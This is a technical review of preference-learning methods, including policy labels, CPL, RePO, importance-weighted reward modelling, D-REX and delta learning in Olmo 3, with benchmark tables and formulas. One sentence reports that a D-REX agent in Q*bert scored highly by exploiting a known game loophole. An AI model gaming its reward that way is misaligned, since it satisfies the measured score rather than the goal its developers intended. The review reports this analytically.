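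Taranovic and colleagues also tested the methods with ten people, who each compared 50 pairs of videos for Button Press and 50 for Door Open. Each training run used one person's choices. On Door Open, the new method succeeded in 82% or 86% of attempts, depending on the network, while imitation reached 74%, P-IQL 64% and CPL 56%. On Button Press, all the methods scored between 45% and 57%. CPL also did worse than imitation on Door Open with 50 comparisons from the simulated rater, so its weak result there with people doesn't necessarily mean that they judged by something other than optimal advantage.

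Hejna and colleagues had earlier tested CPL on people's comparisons of simulated walking and hopping robots. Two of their datasets mix the behaviour of a mediocre policy and an expert, and two contain a single policy's behaviour at many stages of its training. CPL beat P-IQL on three of the four without policy labels. On the fourth, it scored 48 to P-IQL's 72. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the one person who rated those clips followed rules planned in advance. The test used only 100 or 500 comparisons per dataset, but it shows that CPL can learn from people's judgements of mixed data.

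### What a fair test would vary

A better experiment would change one thing at a time. Several useful comparisons need only small additions to the existing setup:

| Comparison | Question it would answer |
|---|---|
| CPL with the weights of pseudo-label PPL, and ordinary CPL | Do the weights explain PPL's lead on homogeneous data? |
| True labels and labels from the wrong controller | Does it matter which controller produced a segment? |
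| PPL on mixed data, and CPL on the better controller's segments only | Are names and success rates enough? |
| A rater who uses optimal advantage, and one who uses behaviour-policy regret | Do labels help an algorithm interpret the rater's choices? |
| Deterministic tasks and tasks with random events | Do labels help separate bad policies from bad luck? |

All the methods would need the same dropout and similar amounts of tuning. The developer would also have to choose when to stop training without using the final test results, and run more than four seeds, since some of the current differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

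The most direct test of likelihood mismatch is to change the score the simulated rater uses. If labels help by correcting the mismatch, true labels should beat pseudo-labels by more when the rater uses behaviour-policy regret than when it uses optimal advantage. If the margin is just as large with optimal advantage, the labels are probably helping the algorithm imitate the better controller. The controllers would need to differ in skill but be equally predictable, because PPL's sampled loss responds to how predictable their actions are even when both controllers are equally good.

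## Language models: tests with and without the generator's probabilities

Both of Cho and colleagues' main reasons for using policy labels are weaker when the policy is a language model. The environment adds no randomness to the text a model writes, so chance can't make a good policy look bad. People who rate chatbots also usually read complete answers, so they don't have to consider what would have happened next.

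*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* makes the main counterargument, which is that people also judge unfinished reasoning by imagining how it will continue. If they know which model is writing, a policy label could then matter even without chance. But the paper's main experiments don't test this, because they compare only complete answers, and the judges had no information about which model wrote each one. If labels improve training in these experiments, it can't be by correcting a misinterpretation of the judges' preferences.

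### Two datasets

The researchers trained models with both RePO, which uses the generator's probabilities, and RePO_det, which doesn't. The two losses are otherwise the same, so the difference in their results measures the effect of using those probabilities.

For chat, four Qwen models, ranging from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, each answered the same 16,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection. GPT-5-mini scored every answer from 1 to 5 on following instructions, helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness. For each prompt, the answer with the highest average score became the preferred one, and a random choice among the other three became the rejected one.

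For mathematics, a single model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, wrote eight solutions to each problem from the training sets of GSM8K and MATH, two standard benchmarks. A program checked the final answers, and the researchers paired correct solutions with incorrect ones. They report about 69,000 pairs in the main text and about 63,000 in an appendix.

They then trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on each dataset, so the model being trained never generated its own pairs. The stored probabilities may also be slightly wrong, because the generators sampled with settings that make unlikely tokens rarer or exclude them, and the paper doesn't specify whether the probabilities account for these settings.

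### Chat: a small gain from the labels

The researchers tested the chat models on three benchmarks that use language models as judges. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measure the percentage of comparisons in which the judge prefers the trained model's answer to a standard one. AlpacaEval 2 also has a length-controlled version, which corrects for judges' preference for longer answers. MT-Bench gives a score out of 10, here from two different judges.

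| Model and method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench (GPT-4.1 / GPT-5.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, DPO | 23.9 | 25.8 | 23.4 | 6.00 / 4.81 |
| 1.7B, KTO | 34.7 | 38.9 | 30.4 | 6.92 / 5.32 |
| 1.7B, RePO_det | 35.0 | 41.4 | 26.6 | 6.89 / 5.16 |
| 1.7B, RePO | 36.6 | 43.7 | 27.1 | 6.88 / 5.43 |
| 4B, DPO | 32.9 | 33.9 | 44.5 | 6.79 / 5.74 |
| 4B, KTO | 52.3 | 55.8 | 63.9 | 8.22 / 6.93 |
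| 4B, RePO_det | 51.7 | 55.5 | 59.9 | 8.18 / 6.97 |
| 4B, RePO | 55.1 | 60.1 | 60.1 | 8.09 / 6.78 |

On the length-controlled measure, RePO leads DPO by 12.7 points for the smaller model and 22.2 for the larger one. RePO_det, which uses no information about the generators, leads DPO by 11.1 and 18.8 points, or about 85% of RePO's lead.

The labels add 1.7 and 3.4 points to the length-corrected win rates and 2.2 and 4.6 points to the raw ones, so correcting for length removes about a quarter of their benefit. This fits the earlier calculation that RePO_det's score depends heavily on answer length and that true labels reduce this dependence.

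The other benchmarks give little evidence that labels help. RePO leads RePO_det by half a point or less on Arena-Hard, and RePO_det scores higher in three of the four MT-Bench comparisons. The researchers report one result for each chat model, with no repeated training runs. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, so each raw win rate has a standard error of up to 1.8 points, before counting variation between training runs. The 4.6-point gain for the larger model may be real, but the other gains could easily be noise.

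KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization) performs about as well as RePO, even though it learns from single answers marked good or bad and needs neither pairs nor policy labels. RePO scores higher on AlpacaEval 2, but KTO scores higher in five of their six other comparisons. The large lead over DPO therefore doesn't depend on modelling regret, and it may partly reflect how poorly DPO did on this data.

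### Mathematics: no clear difference

In the first mathematics test, each model gave its most likely solution to every problem. Each cell shows the percentage of correct answers for DPO / KTO / RePO_det / RePO.

| Test | 1.7B model | 4B model |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.3 / 79.7 / 80.7 / 80.5 | 87.9 / 90.8 / 91.1 / 90.6 |
| MATH | 53.4 / 54.4 / 54.8 / 54.5 | 56.7 / 67.4 / 65.7 / 65.5 |
| MATH500 | 52.8 / 56.6 / 54.4 / 57.4 | 57.8 / 67.6 / 65.4 / 66.2 |
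| AMC23 | 32.5 / 35.0 / 25.0 / 30.0 | 35.0 / 55.0 / 47.5 / 42.5 |
| Minerva | 16.9 / 17.3 / 25.7 / 20.6 | 27.2 / 25.7 / 23.5 / 22.4 |

RePO_det, the version without generator probabilities, is ahead of RePO in seven of the ten comparisons, but this doesn't show that using those probabilities does harm. AMC23 has only 40 problems, so a five-point difference there amounts to two problems. When the researchers repeated the tests with random sampling and five seeds, RePO had the higher average in six of the ten comparisons, and the confidence intervals overlapped in all ten. On Minerva, RePO_det's five-point lead with the smaller model became a half-point deficit. The seeds vary only the sampling of solutions, so differences between training runs could add more noise.

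With the 4B model, KTO beats RePO on all five tests. It also does so with random sampling, where the confidence intervals overlap only on AMC23. With the 1.7B model, the two methods are closer, and RePO does clearly better on Minerva.

The comparison with DPO is less reliable. The researchers tuned only RePO and RePO_det for mathematics and gave them ten times the learning rate of the other methods. DPO training lowered the 4B model's MATH score from 61.2% to 56.7%, which suggests that something was wrong with the setup. A later table gives DPO 63.7% on the same test, with no explanation for the difference, while RePO's score is unchanged. RePO's lead over DPO is therefore 8.9 points in one table and 1.8 in the other. RePO and RePO_det shared their settings, so these problems don't affect the comparison between them.

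So labels helped somewhat on the dataset with four generators and had no measurable effect on the dataset with one. We'd expect this if labels are useful for data from several generators. But the datasets also differ in the task, the judge and the number of pairs, so the number of generators may not explain the difference. Researchers could test this by having several models write the mathematics solutions, or a single model write the chat responses.

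The researchers also trained Llama models on the mathematics solutions written by Qwen. They used only RePO_det, because the two families divide text into different tokens and the stored probabilities don't match Llama's. RePO_det raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama's score on GSM8K from 20% before this training to 62%, compared with 45% for DPO and 62% for KTO. The researchers conclude that samples can reliably approximate RePO's penalty for later deviations from optimal behaviour. But RePO_det doesn't estimate the generator's probabilities, so its success is better evidence that the method can work without them.

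### Testing unfinished answers

In one experiment that does involve partial reasoning, the researchers removed the last 16 to 80 tokens from correct solutions and added pairs in which the complete solution was preferred to the shortened one. They argue that people distrust unfinished reasoning, and that RePO already has this tendency and so shouldn't need the extra pairs.

With 30,000 extra pairs, DPO's score on GSM8K rose from 72.6% to 77.7% for the smaller model and from 85.2% to 88.6% for the larger one. RePO's scores changed by less than half a point. However, DPO's scores without extra pairs are again different in the main results, at 77.3% and 87.9%. Compared with those scores, the extra pairs improved DPO by less than one point for each model.

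RePO's formula also doesn't automatically favour complete solutions. At the start of training, each additional token usually lowers the score, because the generator tends to give its own tokens a higher probability than another model does. The shortened solution therefore usually starts with the higher score. A simpler explanation for RePO's stable results is that it gives much more weight to the last tokens, which contain the final answer, so the model being trained may learn from the ordinary pairs to finish its solutions.

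A rule produced the labels in this experiment, so the results don't show how people judge unfinished reasoning. A better test of the reply would vary what raters know about the model that wrote a partial solution.

### Reweighting old comparisons

Generator probabilities can also correct for the difference between the answers in an old dataset and those the current model gives. This use doesn't require any theory about how raters judge.

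Suppose answers improve as they get longer, up to 100 words, and then get worse. A crude reward model can only learn that longer is better or that longer is worse. If the old model mostly wrote short answers, the reward model learns that longer is better. The new model then learns to write 200-word answers, even though longer is worse at that length. More comparisons of short answers wouldn't help, but giving more weight to the few long answers in the dataset could.

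Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply a standard statistical correction called *importance weighting*. They multiply each pair's contribution to the reward model's loss by

$$w(x,y_w,y_l)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\mu(y_w\mid x)\,\mu(y_l\mid x)}$$

Here μ is the model that generated the answers and π_θ is the current model. If the current model is three times as likely as the generator to write each of the two answers, the pair gets a weight of 3 × 3 = 9. With enough data, the weighted loss matches the loss on pairs from the current model, if the generator could have written every answer the current model can write.

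The formula assumes that raters judge the same two answers the same way, whichever model wrote them. The full ratio also includes the probability that a rater prefers y_w to y_l, in both the numerator and the denominator. Ackermann and colleagues use the assumption to cancel these two probabilities. If raters judged by behaviour-policy regret, the probabilities could differ and wouldn't cancel. So the method uses policy labels, but its assumption contradicts the main argument that Cho and colleagues give for them.

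Exact weights are hard to use with long texts. If the current model makes every token 10% more likely in two 50-token answers, the weight is about 14,000, and a few such pairs could dominate training. Ackermann and colleagues therefore limit the ratio and raise it to the power 0.001. Under their formula, no weight can exceed about 1.002, and a pair that has become a thousand times less likely still gets a weight of 0.993. This is almost the same as using no weights, except for pairs whose probability has changed enormously.

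### What caused the improvement?

Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts and to answer chat prompts. They used a larger reward model instead of people to label the training pairs and judge the results. Standard training used PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. In their method, they paused training once or twice, gave the same training pairs new weights, retrained the reward model on them, and then continued.

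In summarization, a model with one billion parameters beat the reference summary 62.9% of the time after standard training and 73.6% of the time after training with two retrained reward models, averaged over three runs. Other models also improved, by 3 to 28 points.

Most of this gain may have nothing to do with the weights. At each pause, the method also changes the KL penalty, so that it keeps the policy close to its most recent version instead of the original model. Ackermann and colleagues tested this change separately, with one run for each variant:

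| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with the new KL penalty | 67.5% |
| Full method, one retrained reward model | 68.6% |
| Full method, two retrained reward models | 71.7% |

The new penalty alone adds 7.9 points. Retraining the reward model adds another 1.1 or 4.2, but the full method's results in the main experiment varied by 2 to 3 points between runs. It's also unclear whether the weights caused this extra gain, because the reported tests don't include a reward model retrained without weights. Stronger weights didn't consistently improve results either. With powers of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03, the win rates were 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2%.

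The correction does work in a toy problem where each action is a point on a plane and the reward model is a tiny neural network. When Ackermann and colleagues used the exact weights, the policy came close to the best one after three rounds, while standard training stopped improving early. So the correction can help when the weights are manageable and the reward model is too simple. For long texts, the experiments don't show that the generator's probabilities make much difference.

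### Weights without the generator

An earlier method reweights pairs without knowing where they came from. Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *WPO*, start from a thought experiment. Imagine sampling endless new pairs from the current model and keeping only those that already appear in the dataset. Pairs that the current model is likely to write would turn up more often. They therefore multiply each pair's DPO loss by π_θ(y_w|x)π_θ(y_l|x). Because these products are tiny for long answers, they replace each probability with an average per token:

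$$w(x,y)=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{1/|y|}$$

Here |y| is the number of tokens in the answer. The default weighting also adjusts for how confident the model usually is at each point, so that the model's own answers all get similar weights.

Ackermann and colleagues point out that this isn't a full correction. Suppose the generator wrote answer A nine times as often as answer B, and the current model writes them equally often. The formula gives A and B equal weights, but A still appears in the data nine times as often, so it has nine times the influence. Dividing by the generator's probabilities would remove this imbalance. Zhou and colleagues' formula is correct only if the generator was equally likely to write every answer.

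It improved results anyway. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, averaged over five runs. The old pairs came from other models, and the last two rows also use answers from the model being trained.

| Data and method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 9.5% | 26.0% |
| Old pairs, DPO | 20.6% | 28.2% |
| Old pairs, reweighted | 24.4% | 33.8% |
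| With fresh answers, DPO | 37.9% | 44.2% |
| With fresh answers, reweighted | 42.0% | 45.8% |

Reweighting the old pairs adds 3.8 and 5.6 points. Using fresh answers without reweighting adds 17.3 and 16.0 points, about three to five times as much. Fresh answers require new judgements, so part of their benefit may come from better labels or better preferred answers. Neither method uses the old generators' probabilities.

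### When fresh answers help

Fresh answers without good new judgements are much less useful. Ackermann and colleagues tested a method that samples ten new answers to each prompt, groups them by meaning, and treats an answer from the largest group as preferred to one from another group, so nobody has to judge them. The method did worse than standard training in three of four comparisons. For example, a Qwen model trained this way won 72.8% of the time on summaries, compared with 80.5% after standard training.

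Training on fresh answers sometimes does worse than using old pairs directly. PPO samples new answers throughout training and scores them with the reward model, while DPO uses only the stored pairs. In the same summary experiments, PPO beat DPO by 19 points with a one-billion-parameter model but lost by 17 points with a 2.8-billion-parameter model. DPO also did better when there were few labelled pairs, possibly because the reward model was then too inaccurate for its scores on new answers to be useful.

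Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) found in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that improving the preferred answers consistently improved the trained model, while changing the quality of the rejected answers made little difference. Increasing the gap in quality between the two answers helps mainly because it usually means choosing better preferred answers.

They explain this with a formula for the policy that DPO learns. Let π_w be the distribution of preferred answers in the dataset and π_l the distribution of rejected ones, and assume that the two answers in a pair are drawn independently. Then

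$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

If β is 1 and the rejected answers come from the reference model, π_l and π_ref cancel, so DPO simply learns to imitate the preferred answers. Pan and colleagues similarly conclude that online training amounts to ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers when those answers stay fixed and the current model keeps writing new rejected ones.

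Zhou and colleagues found that it matters more for the rejected answers to come from the current model than for the preferred ones to do so. This seems to conflict with Pan and colleagues' result, but Pan and colleagues varied how good the rejected answers were, not which model wrote them, and their formula shows why the source can matter. Suppose the current model apologises needlessly in 20% of its answers, but only 1% of the dataset's preferred answers and 1% of its rejected answers do so, because other models wrote them. The ratio of these two rates, π_w/π_l, is 1, so DPO leaves the habit at 20%. If the current model writes the rejected answers instead, the ratio is 0.05, and with β at 1 the habit falls to 1%.

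A policy label can't replace the fresh answers here. It would show that the dataset came from models without the habit, but the dataset would still contain very few needless apologies. Reweighting would make those few count more, but it would also make the result much noisier.

The same formula also shows a case where knowing which model wrote each old answer is enough. Suppose a large model wrote all the preferred answers and a small model wrote all the rejected ones. The large model begins half of its answers with "Certainly!", and the small model and the reference model do so 5% of the time. Even if raters don't care about the word, DPO learns to use it in half of its answers when β is 1, and in nearly all of them when β is 0.1. A developer who knows which model wrote each answer can find the pattern and compare only answers from the same model, without knowing either model's probabilities.

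When the model in training writes its own pairs of answers, the developer can record its probabilities without extra work, but they add little to RePO, because its loss then starts out the same as DPO's. The two losses diverge only as training changes the model, and the difference shrinks each time the model writes new answers.

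## Datasets and pipelines: what is recorded and how it is used

Developers often train on comparisons that someone else collected, so they can use only the policy labels that came with the data, unless they can reconstruct the missing ones. Published preference datasets vary in what they record about the policy that generated the responses, from nothing at all to the probability of every token.

### From no label to full probabilities

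Anthropic collected human comparisons to train its early chatbots. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes each entry as a prompt, two responses from a model, and a crowdworker's choice of the more helpful or more harmless one. The description doesn't mention which version of the model wrote the responses, although Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) report in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that Anthropic updated its models about once a week with fresh comparisons.

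UltraFeedback includes at least the name of the model that wrote each answer. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) needed this information in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* to remove all the dataset's answers from models rated near or above Llama 3.2 3B on a public leaderboard.

Some researchers also publish the sampling settings. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) names its generators and gives the temperature, top-p cutoff and maximum answer length. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* has the most detailed labels, which include the log-probability of each token.

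| Preference data | Information about the generator | What a developer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues' clips | None | Use pseudo-labels |
| Anthropic's comparisons, as described in 2022 | None listed | Use pseudo-labels |
| UltraFeedback | Model names | Group or remove answers by model |
| Curci and colleagues' pairs | Model names and sampling settings | Recompute probabilities if the weights are available |
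| The pairs used to train RePO | Model names and token log-probabilities | Compute RePO's sampled loss directly |

### Recovering probabilities from a name

RePO's loss contains the probability that the generator gave to each token, so a developer who knows only the generator's name has to recompute these probabilities. That requires the model's weights, which are often private. For example, *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of open language models, uses some pairs generated by GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, and outsiders don't have the weights of either model.

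The developer also needs the exact tokens. A model can write the same word as one token or as two shorter ones, and these have different probabilities. If the dataset contains only text, splitting it into tokens again may not reproduce the tokens the model wrote. The prompt must also match, including any hidden instructions that came before the user's question.

Sampling settings can change token probabilities a great deal. Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 0.7 and the only alternative 0.3. Curci and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.2, which raises each probability to the fifth power and rescales the results to 0.986 and 0.014. Their top-p setting of 0.9 keeps only the most likely tokens needed to reach a total of 0.9. If the software applies the temperature first, as is usual, only the first token remains and the model always writes it. Its log-probability is then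 0, whereas a calculation that ignores the settings gives −0.36.

In one experiment, Geng and colleagues used *greedy decoding*, where the model always writes its most likely token. Each response then has a log-probability of 0, which is also the value a pseudo-label assigns, so the pseudo-labels are correct for that data and RePO and RePO_det would have the same loss. True labels can add information to the sampled loss only if the generator could have written something else.

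Once the developer has all this, computing the probabilities takes one pass of the generator over each answer. The storage and compute needed are modest. During reinforcement learning, answers from an Olmo 3 reasoning model averaged 14,628 tokens. At four bytes per log-probability, an answer of that length needs about 59 kilobytes, and a dataset of 200,000 pairs of such answers needs 23 gigabytes. If nobody stored the log-probabilities and a 32-billion-parameter model wrote half of the answers, recomputing that half would take roughly 130 hours on one GPU that sustains 400 trillion operations per second. This estimate assumes two operations per parameter per token and ignores the extra compute for attention over long texts.

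The full KL divergence in Cho and colleagues' appendix would need far more storage, because it also uses the probability of every other token the model could have written. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the 23 gigabytes become 2.3 petabytes, so it would be more practical to keep the generator's weights and recompute the probabilities when needed. For a robot, even the full label is small. If a controller draws four-dimensional actions from a Gaussian, eight numbers per step describe its full action distribution, and a 64-step clip needs about two kilobytes.

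### Ranking policies by noise

Some training methods label preferences by which policy produced each trajectory, without asking a rater. Ibarz and colleagues, for example, assumed that a human trajectory is always preferable to the agent's.

*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) introduces Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation (D-REX), which starts with a few demonstrations by a mediocre player. D-REX trains a policy to imitate the player, then runs it at different noise levels. At level ε, the policy takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise acts as trained. D-REX labels each trajectory as preferred to every trajectory generated with more noise. It fits a reward to these preferences, scoring trajectories by partial return, and trains a new policy on that reward.

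For Atari games, Brown and colleagues used five noise levels between 2% and 100% and generated 20 trajectories at each. Any two trajectories with different noise levels form a pair, which gives 4,000 ranked pairs without human judgements. The algorithm requires each trajectory's noise level, but not its action probabilities.

Many of these labels can be wrong without ruining the learned reward. Suppose the poor block controller succeeds 20% of the time, and a noisier version succeeds 10% of the time. The less noisy controller does better in 18% of pairs and worse in 8%, and they tie in the rest. If the reward depends only on whether the robot succeeded, the reward model learns to score success log(0.18/0.08) = 0.81 higher than failure. The wrong labels shrink this gap but don't reverse it.

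D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. A simulated running robot scored 973, compared with 188 for its demonstration, and the Breakout player scored 95, up from 59 for the best demonstration. However, Brown and colleagues trained three policies for each task and reported the one with the highest true reward, which a developer who doesn't know the true reward couldn't do.

The exception was Pong, where D-REX scored −9.5 even though the demonstrations averaged 3.7. Brown and colleagues also trained policies rewarded only with one point for every step they stayed in the game, and D-REX did better than these in every Atari game except Pong. In Q\*bert, D-REX scored 22,544, compared with 850 for the best demonstration, by exploiting a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points.

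D-REX also relies on noise making a policy worse. Brown and colleagues found that performance fell almost steadily as they added noise in their tasks, but *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) objects that this may not hold in more complex tasks. For example, a robot that keeps driving into a corner might escape if it sometimes moved at random. D-REX would then rank the trajectories in which the robot stayed stuck above those in which it escaped.

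### Preferring the larger model

Geng and colleagues apply a similar idea to language models. For each prompt, they take one answer from a small model and another from an even smaller model in the same family, and always label the larger model's answer as preferred. Their *delta learning hypothesis* is that the difference in quality can improve a third model, even if that model already writes better answers than either of them.

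One experiment demonstrates this by counting the bold section headings in a model's answers. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters wrote 5.9 sections on average. Fine-tuning it on answers with three sections reduced this to 4.4. When DPO trained the same model to prefer answers with three sections to answers with two, it wrote 81 sections and turned nearly every word into a heading. The model had learned to prefer more sections, but nothing in the data set an upper limit.

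The main experiment trained Tülu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, using prompts from its developers' preference dataset. For that dataset, the developers had used answers from models with up to about 70 billion parameters and paid roughly $10,000 for GPT-4o to judge the answers. The table gives average scores over 11 benchmarks.

| Preference data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |
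| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |
| The same Qwen 3B and 1.5B answers, judged by GPT-4o | 62.9 |
| Original Tülu 3 preference data | 63.0 |

The Qwen data therefore worked about as well as the original data, even though the larger Qwen model itself scores only 57.5 on these benchmarks.

Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the hypothesis for simple classifiers represented as vectors. They measure a classifier's quality by the cosine of its angle with the ideal classifier. Suppose two teachers have cosines of 0.3 and 0.1, and the student has 0.6. Training moves the student towards the better teacher and away from the worse one. If the vectors have length one, the difference between the teachers has a component of 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 in the ideal direction, so it can help the student even though both teachers are worse than the student. The rest of the difference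 comes from the teachers' errors. When the vectors have many dimensions, random errors rarely line up with the student's own, so they usually do little harm.

### When the larger model's answer is worse

The larger model doesn't always give the better answer. GPT-4o's judgments matched Geng and colleagues' size rule on 80.5% of pairs; in the rest, it rated the smaller model's answer higher or the two as equal. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) tests the rule against known correct answers. In most pairs both answers were wrong, and an exact-match check could tell them apart in only 18% to 24% of pairs. Among those, the rule was right 84% to 89% of the time on tasks for AI agents but only about 66% of the time on reasoning tasks, so about a third of the reasoning labels that could be checked were wrong.

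As with noisy D-REX labels, the model can still learn from such data if the larger model is better on average. It may even learn from pairs in which the preferred answer is wrong and the rejected one is right. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) reports training a model on four kinds of pairs of mathematics solutions, including this kind. All four raised its score, from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%. These gains are small, but they suggest that an improvement after DPO doesn't show that the model learned to prefer correct answers.

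Preferring answers from the model that is better on average doesn't always help either. Geng and colleagues tested all 21 pairs of Qwen 2.5 models. A larger gap in quality generally led to better results, up to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point ratings. But training Tülu to prefer the 72-billion-parameter model's answers to those of the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model made it worse. The researchers suspect that DPO made Tülu less likely to write either answer, although both were better than its own. In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, training a stronger model to prefer a 7-billion-parameter search model's outputs to those of its 3-billion-parameter version also lowered the stronger model's score on one benchmark.

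### When the generator becomes a shortcut

When one model wrote all the preferred answers and another wrote all the rejected ones, training can reward the first model's habits instead of quality, as in the earlier "Certainly!" example. Curci and colleagues calculate how well a single feature, such as the use of bullet points, predicts which answer is preferred. If the feature appears in a fraction p_c of the preferred model's answers and p_r of the other model's, and the models write independently, the accuracy is

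$$\mathrm{Acc} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If the larger model uses bullet points in 70% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, bullet points predict the label 70% of the time, even if they have no effect on quality. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't reduce this figure.

Some real pairs are much easier to tell apart. Qwen3 4B wrote a longer answer than Qwen3 0.6B in 82% of cases, while the preferred answer was longer in only 55% of pairs in a dataset with many generators and a judge. Two Olmo 2 models wrote answers of similar length but formatted them differently. A simple classifier using only features such as bold text and headings could distinguish their answers to maths questions with a score of 83%, where 50% is chance. For another pair of models, the score was 100%.

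Curci and colleagues trained an Olmo 2 model with 1 billion parameters on each type of data. The judged answers from many models raised its average benchmark score by 4.8 points, while data from single pairs of models lowered it by 0.1 points on average. The models they tested got better at picking the preferred answer when trained on single pairs than when trained on the judged data, but their benchmark results improved less. We would expect this if they were learning to recognise which model wrote each answer.

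The judged data differ from the single pairs in both the judge and the number of generators, so the researchers also built a dataset from nine models without a judge. They divided the models into three tiers by benchmark scores and always preferred the answer from the higher tier. A middle-tier model therefore sometimes wrote the preferred answer and sometimes the rejected one, which made its style less useful as a shortcut. Compared with single pairs, the dataset increased the average gain for three of four models, for example from 0.8 to 2.0 points for a Gemma model. The fourth showed no improvement, and the results remained well below those from judged data.

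When every pair in a dataset compares the same two models and the same model's answer is always preferred, a reward model can learn to recognise which model wrote an answer instead of judging its quality. Recording the models' names can't remove this shortcut by itself, because the name and the preference label contain exactly the same information. The developer would need new judgements, or new answers so that both answers in a pair come from the same model.

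It's unclear why Geng and colleagues matched the results of judged data using a single pair of models while Curci and colleagues didn't. The two groups trained different models on different prompts. Geng and colleagues' test with GPT-4o labels doesn't resolve this, because GPT-4o still preferred the larger model's response in about four-fifths of the pairs, so most of the shortcut remained.

### Delta learning in Olmo 3

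*Olmo 3* used delta learning at a larger scale. For 200,000 prompts, it paired a preferred answer from Qwen3 32B with a rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B, with both models reasoning at length before answering. It used this method partly because few open reasoning models were available, which made it hard to assemble a varied pool of answers for a judge.

Fine-tuning a development version of their 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on the larger model's answers reduced its average score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO with both answers raised it to 72.9. The gains were mostly in mathematics, coding and logic. The score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, fell from 79.7 to 75.2.

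For their ordinary chat model, the developers combined delta learning with pairs that GPT-4.1 judged. Their first judged dataset gave worse results than their previous dataset, even though it used newer generators and a better judge. They suspected that most of the generators had become so good that the two answers in a pair barely differed, so they made sure each prompt had some answers from weaker models and always used the worst answer as the rejected one. Which models generated the answers therefore still mattered when a judge chose the labels, because it determined how much the answers could differ.

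They also found that larger models write longer answers, so they limited the difference in length between paired answers to 100 tokens in the chat and multi-turn data. They didn't apply this limit to their reasoning model, noting that longer answers help with reasoning tasks. A pattern that is a harmful shortcut in chat can thus be useful elsewhere, which may be one reason a single pair of models worked well for Olmo 3.

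### Keeping the data up to date

Bai and colleagues describe weekly updates that kept human comparisons close to the current model's behaviour. Olmo 3's preference training doesn't do this. In the reasoning model's dataset, two Qwen models wrote every answer, and the pairs stay the same while Olmo changes.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning, Olmo writes several new answers to each prompt. Programs check the answers to mathematics, coding and instruction-following tasks, and a language model gives chat answers a score between 0 and 1. The developers use these scores instead of new preference data, so no one has to compare two answers. This stage raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average on a set of benchmarks from 72.7 after DPO to 74.1, in a single run.

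Generating the answers takes most of the computing power. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, 20 machines generated answers and 8 trained on them, yet the training machines still spent 75% of their time waiting. To choose prompts that suited the current model, the developers had the 7-billion-parameter model answer each prompt eight times and removed those it solved more than 62.5% of the time. They reused this selection for the larger model to save time and computing power.

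Olmo's reinforcement learning uses the generator's token probabilities, but not to interpret anyone's preferences. The software that generates answers and the software that trains the model can give slightly different probabilities, even with identical weights. To correct for this, the algorithm uses importance weighting, as Ackermann and colleagues do for whole pairs, but gives each token its own weight:

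$$\min\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{train}}}{\pi_{\mathrm{gen}}},\; \rho\right)$$

Here π_gen and π_train are the token's probabilities in the two programs, and ρ limits the weight.

In this system, a version number may not identify the policy that produced an answer. To avoid delays, the developers update the generating model's weights while it is still writing. One version can start an answer and a later version can finish it, partly using the earlier version's stored calculations. No single saved version would reproduce all the token probabilities, so the software has to record them during generation.
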